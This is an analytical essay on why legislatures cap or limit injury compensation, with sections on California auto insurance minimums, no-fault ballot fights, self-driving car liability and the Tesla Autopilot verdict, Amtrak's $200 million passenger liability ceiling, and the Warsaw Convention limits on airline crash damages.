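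The usual explanation for low minimums is that every driver pays the premium and few expect to be badly hurt. California's figures partly support it. The state insurance department estimated that drivers with minimum policies would pay about $60 more a year if the limits rose to 30/60/25. Insurers' trade groups estimated increases of $80 to $150 at most companies and as much as $370 at companies that specialize in minimum policies. The added coverage pays other people, so a driver with no savings, who has little to lose in a lawsuit, would get almost no benefit from the extra $60.

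Only about 26 percent of drivers bought the minimum, and 60 percent already had more than 30/60/25. Most voters who drove could have raised the minimum without paying more themselves. On a simple reading of self-interest, they should have wanted to, since any of them could be hit by a driver with minimum coverage.

About 87 percent of insured California drivers carry coverage that pays them when the driver at fault has no insurance or too little, which explains much of their indifference. The insurer subtracts whatever the at-fault driver's policy paid. Suppose a driver with a minimum policy and no savings causes $60,000 of injuries to one person. The table shows what the victim collects, depending on the victim's own coverage against underinsured drivers.

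| Victim's own cover | Under the 1967 minimum | Under the 2025 minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 (half from each insurer) | $30,000 (all from the other driver's insurer) |
| $100,000 | $60,000 ($45,000 from own insurer) | $60,000 ($30,000 from own insurer) |

Doubling the minimum helps victims who have no cover of their own, such as pedestrians without cars. For victims who have it, the change only affects which insurer pays, though it might eventually lower the price of their cover. Middle-class drivers had already bought their own cover, so few voters had a strong reason to oppose the low minimum.

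The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents the state's trial lawyers, sponsored SB 1107, the 2022 bill to raise the minimums. Bigger policies mean bigger settlements, and lawyers usually take a share. Other supporters included the insurance commissioner, the Teamsters, auto body shops, cyclists and several groups from Latino and low-income neighborhoods. The listed opponents were insurers, their trade associations and a business group that campaigns against lawsuits. No drivers' club appeared on either side. The committee's staff noted that the main supporters and opponents both had money at stake, and advised treating both sides' cost estimates skeptically.

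A similar bill died in 2020 without a hearing in the Assembly's insurance committee. This time the trial lawyers negotiated with the main insurers' group first. *On raising the financial responsibility minimum for auto liability insurance* (Peverini and Tratten, 2022) describes the bargain from the lawyers' side. The insurers accepted minimums of 30/60/15 from January 2025 and 50/100/25 from January 2035. In return, the lawyers accepted rules on one of their favorite tactics, offering to settle for the policy limit by a short deadline. An insurer that unreasonably refuses such an offer can be liable for the whole judgment. These offers must now stay open for at least 30 days. The final deal left out a proposal to end the subtraction shown in the table, a change that would have given insured drivers a reason to care about the bill.

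In the California Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 2023-1* (2023), the commissioner told insurers that the new minimum was the first update in 56 years. The increase restored less than a quarter of what inflation had taken. In 2022 prices, the new $30,000 minimum is 23 percent of the 1967 minimum. If prices rise 3 percent a year from 2022, the $50,000 minimum due in 2035 will be 26 percent of it. California legislators wrote the 2035 increase into the law but removed the original bill's automatic inflation adjustment, so inflation will start eroding the minimum again.

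### Injured passengers

For a few decades many states went beyond low minimums and protected drivers directly with guest statutes, which barred passengers who had not paid for the ride from suing the driver for ordinary carelessness. Connecticut and Iowa passed the first ones in 1927, and at least 27 states eventually had one. Massachusetts took a milder step in 1936 and stopped requiring drivers to insure against injuring their guests.

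Nearly every driver is sometimes a passenger, so these laws are not a clean test of whether voters side with drivers. Voters could as easily have pictured themselves as the passenger injured in a friend's car. Supporters had two arguments that encouraged voters to think as drivers. The first was that a person who kindly gives a lift should not be sued for it. The second was that a driver and passenger who were friends might commit fraud by inventing a careless accident and splitting the insurance money.

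The two arguments conflict. If the driver has no insurance, there is no insurer to defraud, and if the driver has insurance, the driver is not really the one who pays. The hospitality argument was strongest when the first statutes passed, because most cars were uninsured, and it weakened as insurance spread. The California Supreme Court struck down that state's guest statute in *Brown v. Merlo* in 1973, partly because the hospitality argument ignored how common liability insurance had become, as the court explained in a later opinion on FindLaw. Courts in Kansas and North Dakota soon followed, according to *The Constitutionality of the Ohio Guest Statute* (Shumate, 1975).

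In other states, legislators repealed the guest statutes. In a floor debate in the Nebraska Legislature, Senator DeCamp called the fraud argument almost ridiculous, because people would have to wreck a car and injure themselves to set up a claim. He also pointed to Florida, which had repealed its statute and still had plenty of car pools. By 1998 almost no guest statutes remained.

This is moderate evidence for identification. Sympathy for drivers may have helped the laws pass when a driver could lose their house to a judgment, and drivers had little reason to defend the laws once someone else paid the judgments. But insurers also saved money whenever a passenger could not sue, and we can't tell from the statutes whose wishes the legislators were following.

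### No-fault and the ballot of 1988

In 1965 two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, proposed a plan under which most car accidents would have no defendant. Each person's own insurer would promptly pay medical bills and lost wages, whoever had caused the crash. In exchange, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, where O'Connell taught, victims would give up potentially large awards for pain and suffering. About half of what drivers paid for injury liability insurance went to lawyers and other costs of settling fault, so in principle the plan could leave both victims and premium payers better off.

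Massachusetts adopted a modest version of no-fault in 1970. Time reported that the state's required insurance cost $128.37, against a national average of $89, and that the bill ordered a 15 percent cut in premiums for injury cover. The Democratic legislature then amended the Republican governor's bill to extend the cut to collision, fire and theft insurance, even though no-fault did not make those cheaper to provide. Legislators plainly thought voters wanted the reform to lower their premiums.

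Nearly two dozen states passed no-fault laws in a few years, but most were partial. Trial lawyers stopped opposing all no-fault plans and instead tried to keep as much of the old system as they could inside them. Sugarman (1998), in *Quebec's Comprehensive Auto No-Fault Scheme*, considers Michigan and New York the only states that moved even a fair share of serious injuries out of the courts. Some states added no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits. Victims there could use the benefits to cover their bills while holding out for a bigger settlement, and premiums tended to go up.

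Then the no-fault movement stopped, and within a decade a reform that people had called inevitable was in retreat. Consumer Watchdog, a group that opposes no-fault, lists Georgia and Connecticut as states that repealed their laws after 1988, and New Jersey and Pennsylvania as states that made theirs optional. No-fault had been promoted as a way to save money and settle claims faster, but it had stopped doing much of either. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes the retreat mostly to medical costs, which pushed premiums in no-fault states up faster than elsewhere. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, adds that claims kept returning to the courts, and that no-fault claims became slower and more combative, with more lawyers. In *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise*, which draws on congressional testimony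 and thousands of press accounts, she describes the no-fault and tort systems as eventually converging.

Sugarman's explanation is more political. Trial lawyers paid for much of the opposition to no-fault, and Ralph Nader's reputation for selflessness gave it credibility. Insurers were lukewarm, partly because cheaper insurance meant less premium income. The right to sue that victims would give up had also become more valuable, because guest statutes were gone and courts no longer threw out the claims of victims who were slightly at fault. Quebec shows what American voters may have passed up. It replaced lawsuits over car injuries with a public scheme in 1977, and a good driver's yearly payment rose only from about 100 Canadian dollars in 1978 to 142 in 1998.

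The best evidence on voters comes from California in November 1988, when five competing insurance measures appeared on one ballot. Before the vote, the state had one of the freest car insurance markets in the country, according to Reason (1990), a libertarian magazine that disliked the result. Insurers sponsored Proposition 104, a modest no-fault plan that would have restricted awards for pain and suffering in less serious cases. Nader backed Proposition 103, which ordered rate cuts of more than 20 percent and required insurers to get state approval for price changes. The measures' backers spent a total of $83.9 million, according to a *Los Angeles Times* count that Consumer Watchdog cites.

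Proposition 104 lost by 74 percent to 26, and Proposition 103 narrowly won. Both promised relief from high premiums, but the savings were to come from injured people under 104 and from insurance companies under 103. Voters who knew this had an easy choice. Lupia (1994) surveyed voters for *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* and found that many who knew little about the measures voted much as well-informed people did, if they knew where the insurance industry stood.

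The result doesn't prove that Californians would reject any limit on lawsuits, because distrust of the sponsor can't be separated from dislike of the plan. In 1996 a different sponsor, the financial writer Andrew Tobias, put a comprehensive no-fault plan on the ballot with money from Silicon Valley. Some insurers supported it quietly because they feared that open support would hurt it. It lost by 65 to 35. Trial lawyers were again the main funders of the opposition, so the effect of their advertising can't be separated from public opinion in either defeat.

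Proposition 103 also delayed the later increase in the minimum. Insurers needed approval for new rates, so the higher limits enacted in 2022 did not take effect until 2025.

### When the machine drives

In all these fights the driver was the obvious defendant, but a car that drives itself may have no driver to sue. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* now deals with that case. It creates the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a position to drive but isn't driving. While an approved self-driving feature is in control, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to regulators for how the vehicle behaves. The government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

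The immunity protects the person in the seat from prosecution for something the software did, but it doesn't limit victims' compensation. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, explains that people hurt by a self-driving car claim from its insurer under a 2018 act. They can collect without proving that anyone drove carelessly. Regulators can also order the company to make amends if it broke the rules. Parliament protected the party most voters could imagine being without taking anything from the injured. The scheme is still largely untried because the government had not fully implemented the 2024 act by September 2026 (Carrilho, 2026, *UK Automated Vehicles Act*).

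Companies that run cars for money face much higher insurance minimums than private drivers do. California's vehicle code requires a manufacturer to have $5 million of insurance or equivalent security before testing autonomous cars on public roads. Ride-hailing companies use human drivers, but they also had to carry $1 million while a passenger was in the car, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Insurance. The same driver taking a friend to the airport needed only $35,000 of coverage in total, though a crash would hurt the passenger just as much.

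The American case that has drawn the most attention involved a partly automated car. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). Under the British act McGee would have had no immunity, because a system that needs constant watching does not count as self-driving.

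In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and assigned it $43 million of the victims' losses, which totaled about $129 million. Under joint and several liability, Tesla would also have had to cover McGee's $86 million share. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, 82 percent of the $243 million total it owed.

The fault split fits the experiments in which people blamed a human driver more than the machine when both made mistakes. The size of the award fits the finding that jurors are tougher on corporations. Punitive damages let the jury hold McGee mainly responsible for the crash and still make Tesla pay heavily for its part. Tesla disputes both the blame and the sum. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides had agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but disagreed about which compensatory damages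 counted. If only Tesla's $43 million counts, it owes $172 million in all. If the full $129 million counts, the limit is $387 million and the jury's award stands.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* in support of Tesla, joined by the American Tort Reform Association, the technology group NetChoice and the main trade association of property and casualty insurers. Companies that insure drivers would save money if carmakers paid for more crashes, but the insurers seem to have cared more about large verdicts in general.

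Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive award. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a statement from the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. Blaming an ordinary motorist helps Tesla in this appeal, which is roughly the reverse of the guest statutes' treatment of the driver as a generous host.

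### Do low minimums come from drivers' sympathies?

Insurers' resistance probably explains much of the delay after 2020, but it doesn't explain the low minimums very well. Insurers fought compulsory insurance for decades, opposed the original California bill, and got concessions for accepting the final one. The trial lawyers, their main opponents, would gain from high limits, yet their first offer was $30,000, less than a quarter of the 1967 minimum in real terms. They must have thought that asking for the old value back was hopeless. Insurers also had no obvious wish for minimums that differed between states as much as Florida's 10/20/10 and Maine's 50/100/25 did in 2022.

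Concern for poor drivers influenced the California bill. The committee's staff warned that the extra cost would fall on the quarter of drivers who buy the minimum, who were more likely to have low incomes, and suggested reducing the property limit to $15,000. They also worried that some would drop their insurance, when an estimated 16.6 percent of the state's motorists already drove without it. Still, groups from low-income neighborhoods supported the increase, perhaps because their members are also the victims least likely to have other insurance. Concern for poor drivers also doesn't justify letting millionaires carry the same minimum.

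The comparison with ride-hailing supports identification, since lawmakers required nearly 30 times as much cover when a company was going to pay. But it also fits the other explanations. A company can afford more, and ride-hail cars spend more hours on the road. Customers also bear the cost through fares, where few people see it. Rising fares still put pressure on this arrangement. The bill in the Assembly analysis would cut the ride-hail companies' cover for passengers hit by uninsured or underinsured drivers from $1 million to $50,000 per person.

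The identification story is weakest in its claim that drivers kept minimums low because they feared being sued. A low minimum gives a driver no protection from a lawsuit. Someone with a house and savings who imagines causing a crash should want more insurance, and most Californians did buy more than the law required. The record fits better if voters saw themselves as the person paying the premium. The protests in Massachusetts were about rates. No-fault was introduced as a rate cut and lost support when the savings did not appear, and the only insurance measure California voters approved in 1988 promised to make insurers pay for lower bills. The same pressure can lead to limits on lawsuits when politicians blame lawyers for the cost. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a package of changes to car insurance and injury law. *New York Tackles Auto Insurance Fraud and Legal System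 Abuse*, an article in the insurance agents' publication IA Magazine, presented the package as a remedy for some of the highest rates in the country.

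## Railroads, where a ceiling was traded for guaranteed insurance

If voters protect those whose position they can imagine being in, they should give railroads little help, because almost any voter could cause a car crash but very few could ever be in a railroad's position after a train crash. Railroads did get little help in the nineteenth century. In 1997, though, Congress limited the total that passengers hurt in a single train accident could recover. Republicans and Democrats both supported the limit, which was part of a law to rescue Amtrak, the national passenger railroad.

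### Death claims and the states that banned ceilings

Under the old common law, a claim for an injury usually died with the injured person, so a railroad might have to pay a passenger it crippled but owe nothing to the family of one it killed. Britain gave families a right to sue in 1846, and American states quickly copied it. Many of the new statutes set a ceiling on damages. Witt (2004), in *Lessons from History*, names a dozen states with ceilings, usually $3,000 or $5,000.

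These ceilings came in laws that gave families more than they had before, but many people still resented the ceilings. Pennsylvania's 1874 constitution barred the legislature from limiting what anyone could recover for a death or injury, and in 1889 the state's supreme court used that ban to strike down a $5,000 ceiling in a case against the Pennsylvania Railroad. New York's 1894 constitution barred such limits for deaths, and by 1913 eight states had some ban of this kind.

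Legislators were also hard on railroads in particular. Massachusetts began in 1840 by making them pay for fires started by engine sparks, even if the crew had been careful, and other states followed. Farmers could easily imagine themselves as victims of these fires, but not as railroad owners. The railroads argued in court that the laws took their property unlawfully, but Witt found that they lost every time, including before the US Supreme Court in 1897.

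This fits identification fairly well, but most of the death statutes covered every kind of defendant, so the bans were not aimed only at railroads. Most of the bans were also part of new constitutions, so they don't show how people would have voted on a ceiling by itself. A state constitution cannot overrule Congress, which became important a century later.

### Rail workers and the 1908 Act

Railroad workers faced much more danger than passengers. In the year to June 1889, the companies reported 1,972 workers killed and 20,028 injured. Among the crews who ran the trains, one in 117 died and one in 12 was hurt, according to *Risk, Disability, and Citizenship* (Williams-Searle, 2008). The railroad unions, called brotherhoods, compared their members to soldiers. President Benjamin Harrison took up the comparison, telling Congress that these men faced a peril "as great as that of a soldier in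 time of war". The brotherhoods first hoped for federal pensions like those of Civil War veterans but did not get them.

Railroad workers instead got the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, after the Supreme Court struck down a broader version from 1906. Until then, a worker usually recovered nothing if a fellow worker had helped cause the accident, or if he was slightly careless himself. The act abolished the fellow-worker defense and required juries to reduce the award by the worker's share of the fault. The Supreme Court later read the act to let an injured worker recover his expenses, lost time and reduced earning power, as well as payment for suffering.

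The act set no ceiling. Most other American workers soon came under workers' compensation, which paid fixed sums, often according to which part of the body was injured. Williams-Searle argues that railroaders disliked being priced like machine parts and wanted a jury to judge each man's case. At first the companies preferred juries too, because they trusted the courts. After workers began winning regularly, the companies asked for fixed compensation but didn't get it.

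Few members of the public worked on trains, so comparing railroad workers to soldiers probably helped by giving people a reason to sympathize with them. The brotherhoods also had members who knew they might be hurt, which solved the problem of organizing future victims. Train passengers have never had an organization as strong.

### How Amtrak's passengers got a ceiling

By 1997 Amtrak was close to bankruptcy. Congress was setting aside $2.3 billion for it in a tax bill, but Amtrak could not have the money until Congress also passed an Amtrak reform law. The tax bill did not specify the reforms (Government Executive, *Amtrak Reforms Approved*, 1997), so anyone with a proposal about passenger trains could try to attach it to the reform law.

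Freight railroads own much of the track that Amtrak uses. Under the House Republicans' bill, Amtrak would have had to pay the damages from an Amtrak accident on that track even if the freight railroad had caused it. The bill also limited each passenger's damages for pain and other non-financial harm to $250,000 more than the passenger's financial loss, and punitive damages to the greater of $250,000 and three times that loss.

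Public Citizen's *Railroad Giant CSX Seeks Huge Government Bailout In Amtrak Bill* (1997) set out the case against the ceiling. CSX and Union Pacific, two of the largest freight railroads, had given $4.1 million to candidates and parties since 1995. CSX had also hired the former chief of staff of Bud Shuster, the committee chairman in charge of the bill, to lobby on its liability sections. The consumer group also had a sympathetic victim in Paul Palank, a 35-year-old Miami police sergeant who was one of eight passengers killed in 1991 when an Amtrak train derailed at a defective switch on CSX track. A jury had just ordered CSX to pay his family $56.1 million, and the judge had called the company's conduct "borderline criminal".

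The table applies the House bill, and the law Congress eventually passed, to the Palank family's award.

| Part of the award | Jury's verdict | House bill | Law as passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial loss | $3.1 million | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Non-financial harm | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Punitive damages | $50.0 million | $9.3 million | $50.0 million |
| Total | $56.1 million | $15.4 million | $56.1 million, if all passengers' awards from the crash total no more than $200 million |

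The House bill's limit on non-financial harm would have hurt passengers with small incomes most, because the limit rose with financial loss.

Two years earlier the House had passed a nearly identical bill, *H.R.1788*, by 406 votes to 4, with support from unions and the Clinton administration. By October 1997 the unions had turned against the bill, mainly over job protections, and many Democrats went with them. Bob Wise of West Virginia, who had voted for the earlier bill, now also attacked the limits on passengers' claims (Congressional Record, 1997). The earlier vote is good evidence that injured passengers had no organized voice in Congress, because almost nobody voted against the limits on their claims while the unions supported the bill.

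The bill passed committee by only 36 votes to 30, and the administration threatened a veto. The Senate then worked out a compromise, which it passed without objection. The House accepted its liability section unchanged on November 13. The Congressional Record prints the final text, which had four main parts:

- All passengers hurt in one accident could recover at most $200 million between them, from all defendants together and including punitive damages.
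- Amtrak had to carry at least $200 million of liability cover per accident, through insurance or its own funds.
- Passenger railroads could sign contracts deciding who would pay claims.
- Rail workers kept their rights under the 1908 act.

Amtrak wanted the ceiling, and its president, Tom Downs, told Congress in 1996 that limits on liability were "essential for our economic future" (Sullivan 2015, *Amtrak could pay no more than $200 million to crash victims*). Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Republican senator from Texas, wanted to know how much the worst case would cost. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, compared the ceiling to the limits airlines had.

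The insurance requirement ensured that there would be money for Amtrak's victims, but it cost Amtrak very little. Government auditors had reported in 1995 that Amtrak already had about $200 million of liability insurance, which matched the ceiling, so the company gave up only the freedom to buy less. Commuter railroads got an even better deal. The ceiling protects them too, but no federal law requires them to insure up to it, according to the insurance broker Aon's *Commuter Rail Liability Cap Increase*.

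Freight railroads got less than they wanted. Amtrak did not have to cover their mistakes, but it could agree to, and a railroad that owns the track can insist on it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2004 that freight railroads typically required commuter agencies to buy insurance and to cover them for any liability from commuter train accidents, saying they were protecting their shareholders. It remained unclear how much misconduct such a contract could cover. In 2009 GAO reported that the federal rail regulator would not make Amtrak cover a freight railroad's own gross negligence, but that a federal appeals court had overturned a ruling against such coverage.

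The ceiling helps freight railroads only when the victims are passengers. The statute limits passengers' awards "against all defendants" and lists "any rail carrier" among them, although a 2026 draft from federal rail advisers describes freight operators as outside the ceiling. The ceiling does not apply to people who live beside the track, so it did not limit claims by residents of East Palestine, Ohio, where a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in 2023.

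The freight railroads' money probably helped put their proposals into the House bill, but it did not get them through the Senate and past a threatened veto. The final deal was better for most injured passengers than the House bill, because the House bill's limit on each person's award would have applied even in ordinary accidents, while the deal's $200 million total limit applies only in disasters. Sullivan found no earlier case in which Amtrak had owed that much for one accident.

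In the final House debate, supporters talked about saving trains and jobs. James Oberstar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on the committee, warned that Amtrak's banks might not renew its credit in December without the law. Gerald Solomon of New York spoke of what Amtrak meant to his district, and Jerrold Nadler of New York City mentioned the millions of commuters whose trains used Amtrak's tracks. According to the Congressional Record, Wise listed liability among the controversies that negotiators had settled. Members considered passengers who might lose their trains, but not passengers who might be hurt on one.

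A ceiling was easy to pass in these conditions, and it did not require many voters to sympathize with a railroad company. Public money depended on the bill, Congress was about to adjourn, and the people who would lose were future passengers, who were scattered and could not yet be identified.

### Dividing $200 million after Chatsworth

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train run by Metrolink, a public agency in Southern California, hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on near Chatsworth in Los Angeles County. The Metrolink engineer had been texting and missed a red signal. He and 24 passengers died, and more than 100 people were injured.

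Amtrak was not involved, but the ceiling meant to save that public railroad from bankruptcy now protected Metrolink and the engineer's employer, Connex. Connex was a subsidiary of the French multinational Veolia. Metrolink and Connex agreed to a $200 million settlement fund, and a federal judge released them from further liability in an order that took effect in February 2011, according to Claims Journal (2011).

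Peter Lichtman, a state judge, then had to divide the money among 122 claimants. He held daily hearings for three months and privately set a tentative award after each one. The Los Angeles Times' *Compensation determined for Metrolink crash victims* reports that these awards totaled $264 million, even though he had kept the ceiling in mind. The fund could pay 76 percent of that total. The victims' lawyers had asked for $320 million to $350 million, and Lichtman thought separate trials might have produced about that much or more, according to Insurance Journal.

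His awards ranged from $12,000, for a survivor with emotional harm, to $9 million, for Racheal Mofya, an exchange student who had severe burns and a fractured skull and had lost part of her brain. Families who had lost someone who supported them received $4.2 million on average, and families who had lost a child received $1.2 million.

Some people lost far more than 24 cents on the dollar. LAist's *Chatsworth crash survivors, victims learn their share of $200 million settlement* describes a law student whose brain injury had probably ended her plans to become a lawyer. Her attorney put her financial losses at $2.5 million, not counting pain and suffering, and she received $400,000, or 16 cents on the dollar. Lichtman did not explain how he had reduced the awards to fit the settlement.

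Juan Magdaleno, whose 19-year-old sister died, told the Los Angeles Times that "with the cap, the more people die, the less their lives were worth". If the crash had caused half as much harm, Lichtman could have paid every tentative award in full.

In 2010 some Californians in Congress sought to raise the ceiling to $500 million, but rail industry lobbyists defeated the bill. The next year members of both parties asked Veolia to add money voluntarily. Veolia issued a statement saying the settlement had brought "closure", and the victims remained at least $64 million short.

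### Philadelphia and the increase

On May 12, 2015, an Amtrak train from Washington to New York took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Pennsylvania's old ban on liability ceilings did not help the passengers, because the federal ceiling overrode it. The ceiling did not apply to the Amtrak employee who filed the first lawsuit, because Congress had excluded workers from it.

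Within a week, Senator Bill Nelson of Florida filed a bill to replace the $200 million limit, which he called "outdated" (Canadian Underwriter, *U.S. senator files legislation to replace cap on damages*, 2015). Some Republicans objected. Don Young of Alaska complained to NPR that the country had too many lawyers and that more money would not bring back the dead (KUNR, 2015).

The increase passed in December as part of a large transportation funding law. In October, *The Impact of Raising Insurance Liability Caps* (2015), from the transit industry association APTA, had described an earlier version as "buried" in a bill of more than 1,000 pages. Congress set the ceiling for the Philadelphia crash at $295 million, although the crash had already happened. Congress did nothing for the Chatsworth victims, whose tentative awards would all have fit under the new figure.

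Amtrak settled with the Philadelphia passengers for $265 million 17 months after the crash, according to WHYY's *Amtrak settles deadly Philadelphia derailment for $265 million*. Under the old ceiling they could have received at most about 75% of that amount. The settlement was $30 million below the new ceiling, but that doesn't prove the victims were fully compensated, because both sides knew the most a court could award and the passengers' lawyers wanted to avoid years of delay.

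The Chatsworth crash killed three times as many people as the Philadelphia crash, but Congress raised the ceiling only after Philadelphia. The 2015 increase was smaller than the one the Californians had sought, and it was part of a funding bill. The Philadelphia crash also involved an Amtrak train, on a line that many politicians and journalists ride. Two crashes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the increase, like the original ceiling, passed in a bill that Congress wanted for other reasons.

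The increase was also smaller than it looks, because the 2015 law only adjusts the $200 million cap for inflation since December 1997, with updates every five years. After two disasters, passengers have roughly the same protection in real terms that Congress gave them in 1997. The cap rose to $294,278,983 in 2016, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch's *DOT Establishes Inflation-Adjusted Liability Cap* (2016), and to $322,864,228 in 2021. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation raised it 24 percent to $401.9 million, effective in August.

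### The campaign to bring the ceiling back down

Before the ceiling was adjusted for inflation, its real value fell unless Congress raised it. Now the railroads have to ask Congress for a law if they want it lowered.

In October 2025 Representative Troy Nehls of Texas introduced a bill to delay the 2026 increase in the liability ceiling until 90 days after the official notice. The current rule allows 30 days, but agencies often need four to six months to arrange insurance, according to the Passenger Rail Advisory Committee's *Rail Passenger Liability Insurance and Indemnification Reform* (2026). The report, a subcommittee draft on which the full committee had not acted, goes further than the bill. It recommends returning the ceiling to $200 million or ending the automatic adjustment. A $200 million ceiling today would be worth about $100 million in 1997 money, half the value of the original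 ceiling.

The subcommittee argues that premiums have risen, even though trains have become safer, because fewer insurers have been willing to sell large policies since 2019. It also suggests that the government cover losses above the ceiling until the industry builds a reserve. That could leave victims no worse off, depending on how much the government paid. Without that coverage, the railroads' savings would come at the expense of people hurt in the worst crashes.

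Even the Rail Passengers Association worries about premiums. It points out that claims are rare and usually far below the ceiling, and warns that insurance costs could force some agencies to cut or suspend service. That fear is reasonable for people who depend on the trains, because every regular rider would notice a canceled line within days, while a lower ceiling would hurt only the victims of a rare, very large crash.

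## Aviation, where passengers fought one limit and pilots sought another

Like rail riders, people who fly have had to choose between affordable service and fuller compensation, and they have not all made the same choice. Advocates for airline passengers fought a cap on crash damages for decades, until the airlines gave it up. Private pilots, who are much more likely to crash, campaigned for a law that limited their own right to sue.

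### The $8,300 ceiling

Governments limited international airlines' liability when few people had ever flown. They negotiated the Warsaw Convention at conferences in Paris in 1925 and Warsaw in 1929, setting a limit of 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300, for each passenger killed or injured on an international trip. According to Chief Judge Robinson (1985), in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983*, the treaty was meant to give countries with different legal systems common rules for tickets and claims and, more importantly, to limit airlines' liability so that a young industry could attract capital.

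In exchange, passengers no longer had to prove that the airline had been careless. The airline had to pay unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm, or that it could not have taken them. The limit did not apply if the claimant proved "willful misconduct", or if the airline had let the passenger board without a ticket. When the United States joined in 1934, Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the Senate that the limit would also help passengers by reducing lawsuits and probably fares.

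Talk of amending the treaty began as early as 1935, according to Andreas Lowenfeld and Allan Mendelsohn's 1967 history in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Robinson relied on. In 1955, a conference at The Hague agreed to double the limit to $16,600. The United States signed the resulting Hague Protocol but did not ratify it, because even the higher limit was unpopular at home.

The ceiling greatly reduced what families received. Between 1950 and 1964, US settlements for passenger deaths averaged $6,489 for families whose claims came under the treaty and $38,499 for other families, according to figures cited in FitzGerald's *Liability Rules in the International Carriage of Passengers by Air* (1966). When relatives sued over the deaths of 62 passengers on an Air France plane chartered by members of the Atlanta Art Association, the airline argued that it owed at most $8,291.87 for each, or about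 $514,000 in total, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Bates Block et al., Appellants, v. Compagnie Nationale Air France, Appellee* (1967).

### The threat to leave the treaty

In 1965 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the Hague Protocol, which Senator Robert Kennedy of New York fought. Congress also considered requiring extra insurance for passengers, but the plan failed. The State Department asked the leading American international airlines to voluntarily accept claims of up to $100,000, but they could not agree. About 98 airlines offered $50,000 on trips to and from the United States, which the government considered too little.

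On November 15, 1965, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Warsaw Convention. It said it objected only to the low liability limit, and offered to stay if airlines accepted a limit of at least $75,000. FitzGerald writes that the government was concerned with protecting Americans of "practically all economic levels", who were flying abroad in growing numbers. By then, many more voters could imagine themselves on an international flight than in 1934.

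A higher ceiling would not have cost passengers much. British and American estimates put the cost of insuring a $100,000 limit at 96 to 98 cents for every thousand miles a paying passenger flew, or about $3.40 on a 3,500-mile flight. Even so, a special meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, could not settle on a figure. On May 13, 1966, after 34 airlines had agreed to a $75,000 limit, the United States canceled its notice of withdrawal, two days before it would have taken effect. Nearly all of those airlines also agreed to pay up to that amount even if they had done nothing wrong.

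By 1983, inflation had also cut the value of the new ceiling by about two-thirds. Kennelly (1975), in *Aviation Law*, pointed out that the limit might apply to someone who died on a flight within the United States if that person's ticket continued to London. Two people in adjoining seats could therefore have very different claims.

### The Senate's refusal and the airlines' surrender

Governments proposed another set of amendments in 1975, the Montreal Protocols. One would have raised the liability limit per passenger to about $100,000 and made it unbreakable, even in cases of willful misconduct by the airline. The airlines and the Reagan administration also backed a supplemental plan, funded by a $2 charge per trip, that would have raised total compensation to about $300,000.

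In *Liability Without Limit*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called this paying more for less. He calculated that airlines already carried $400 million to $500 million of insurance per accident, and that each passenger paid less than 30 cents a trip for it. He also argued that lawsuits exposed safety problems that airlines wanted to keep quiet. Supporters replied that families would receive money promptly without proving fault, and that less of it would go to lawyers. Nader thought the attack on lawyers was much less persuasive once several consumer groups had opposed the plan.

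The table shows what a family with a provable loss of $1 million could collect under each arrangement. The last row uses the 1999 treaty, with its amounts converted to dollars at their 2003 value.

| Arrangement | Airline proves it was not at fault | Airline was careless | Family proves willful misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw Convention, 1934 | $0 | $8,300 | $1 million |
| Airlines' agreement, 1966 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $1 million |
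| Montreal Protocols and extra plan, 1983 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Montreal Convention, 1999 | $135,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

Nader described the existing system as liability without limit, which was true only for families who could prove willful misconduct. The 1983 plan would have quadrupled the maximum for everyone else. Its opponents gave up that increase because they objected to any ceiling on what a prosperous industry owed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Montreal Protocol No. 4* (1998) recounts their argument that a limit meant for an infant industry made no sense for companies with large resources and plenty of insurance. The Senate voted 50 to 42 for the protocols, short of the 62 votes needed for the two-thirds majority a treaty requires.

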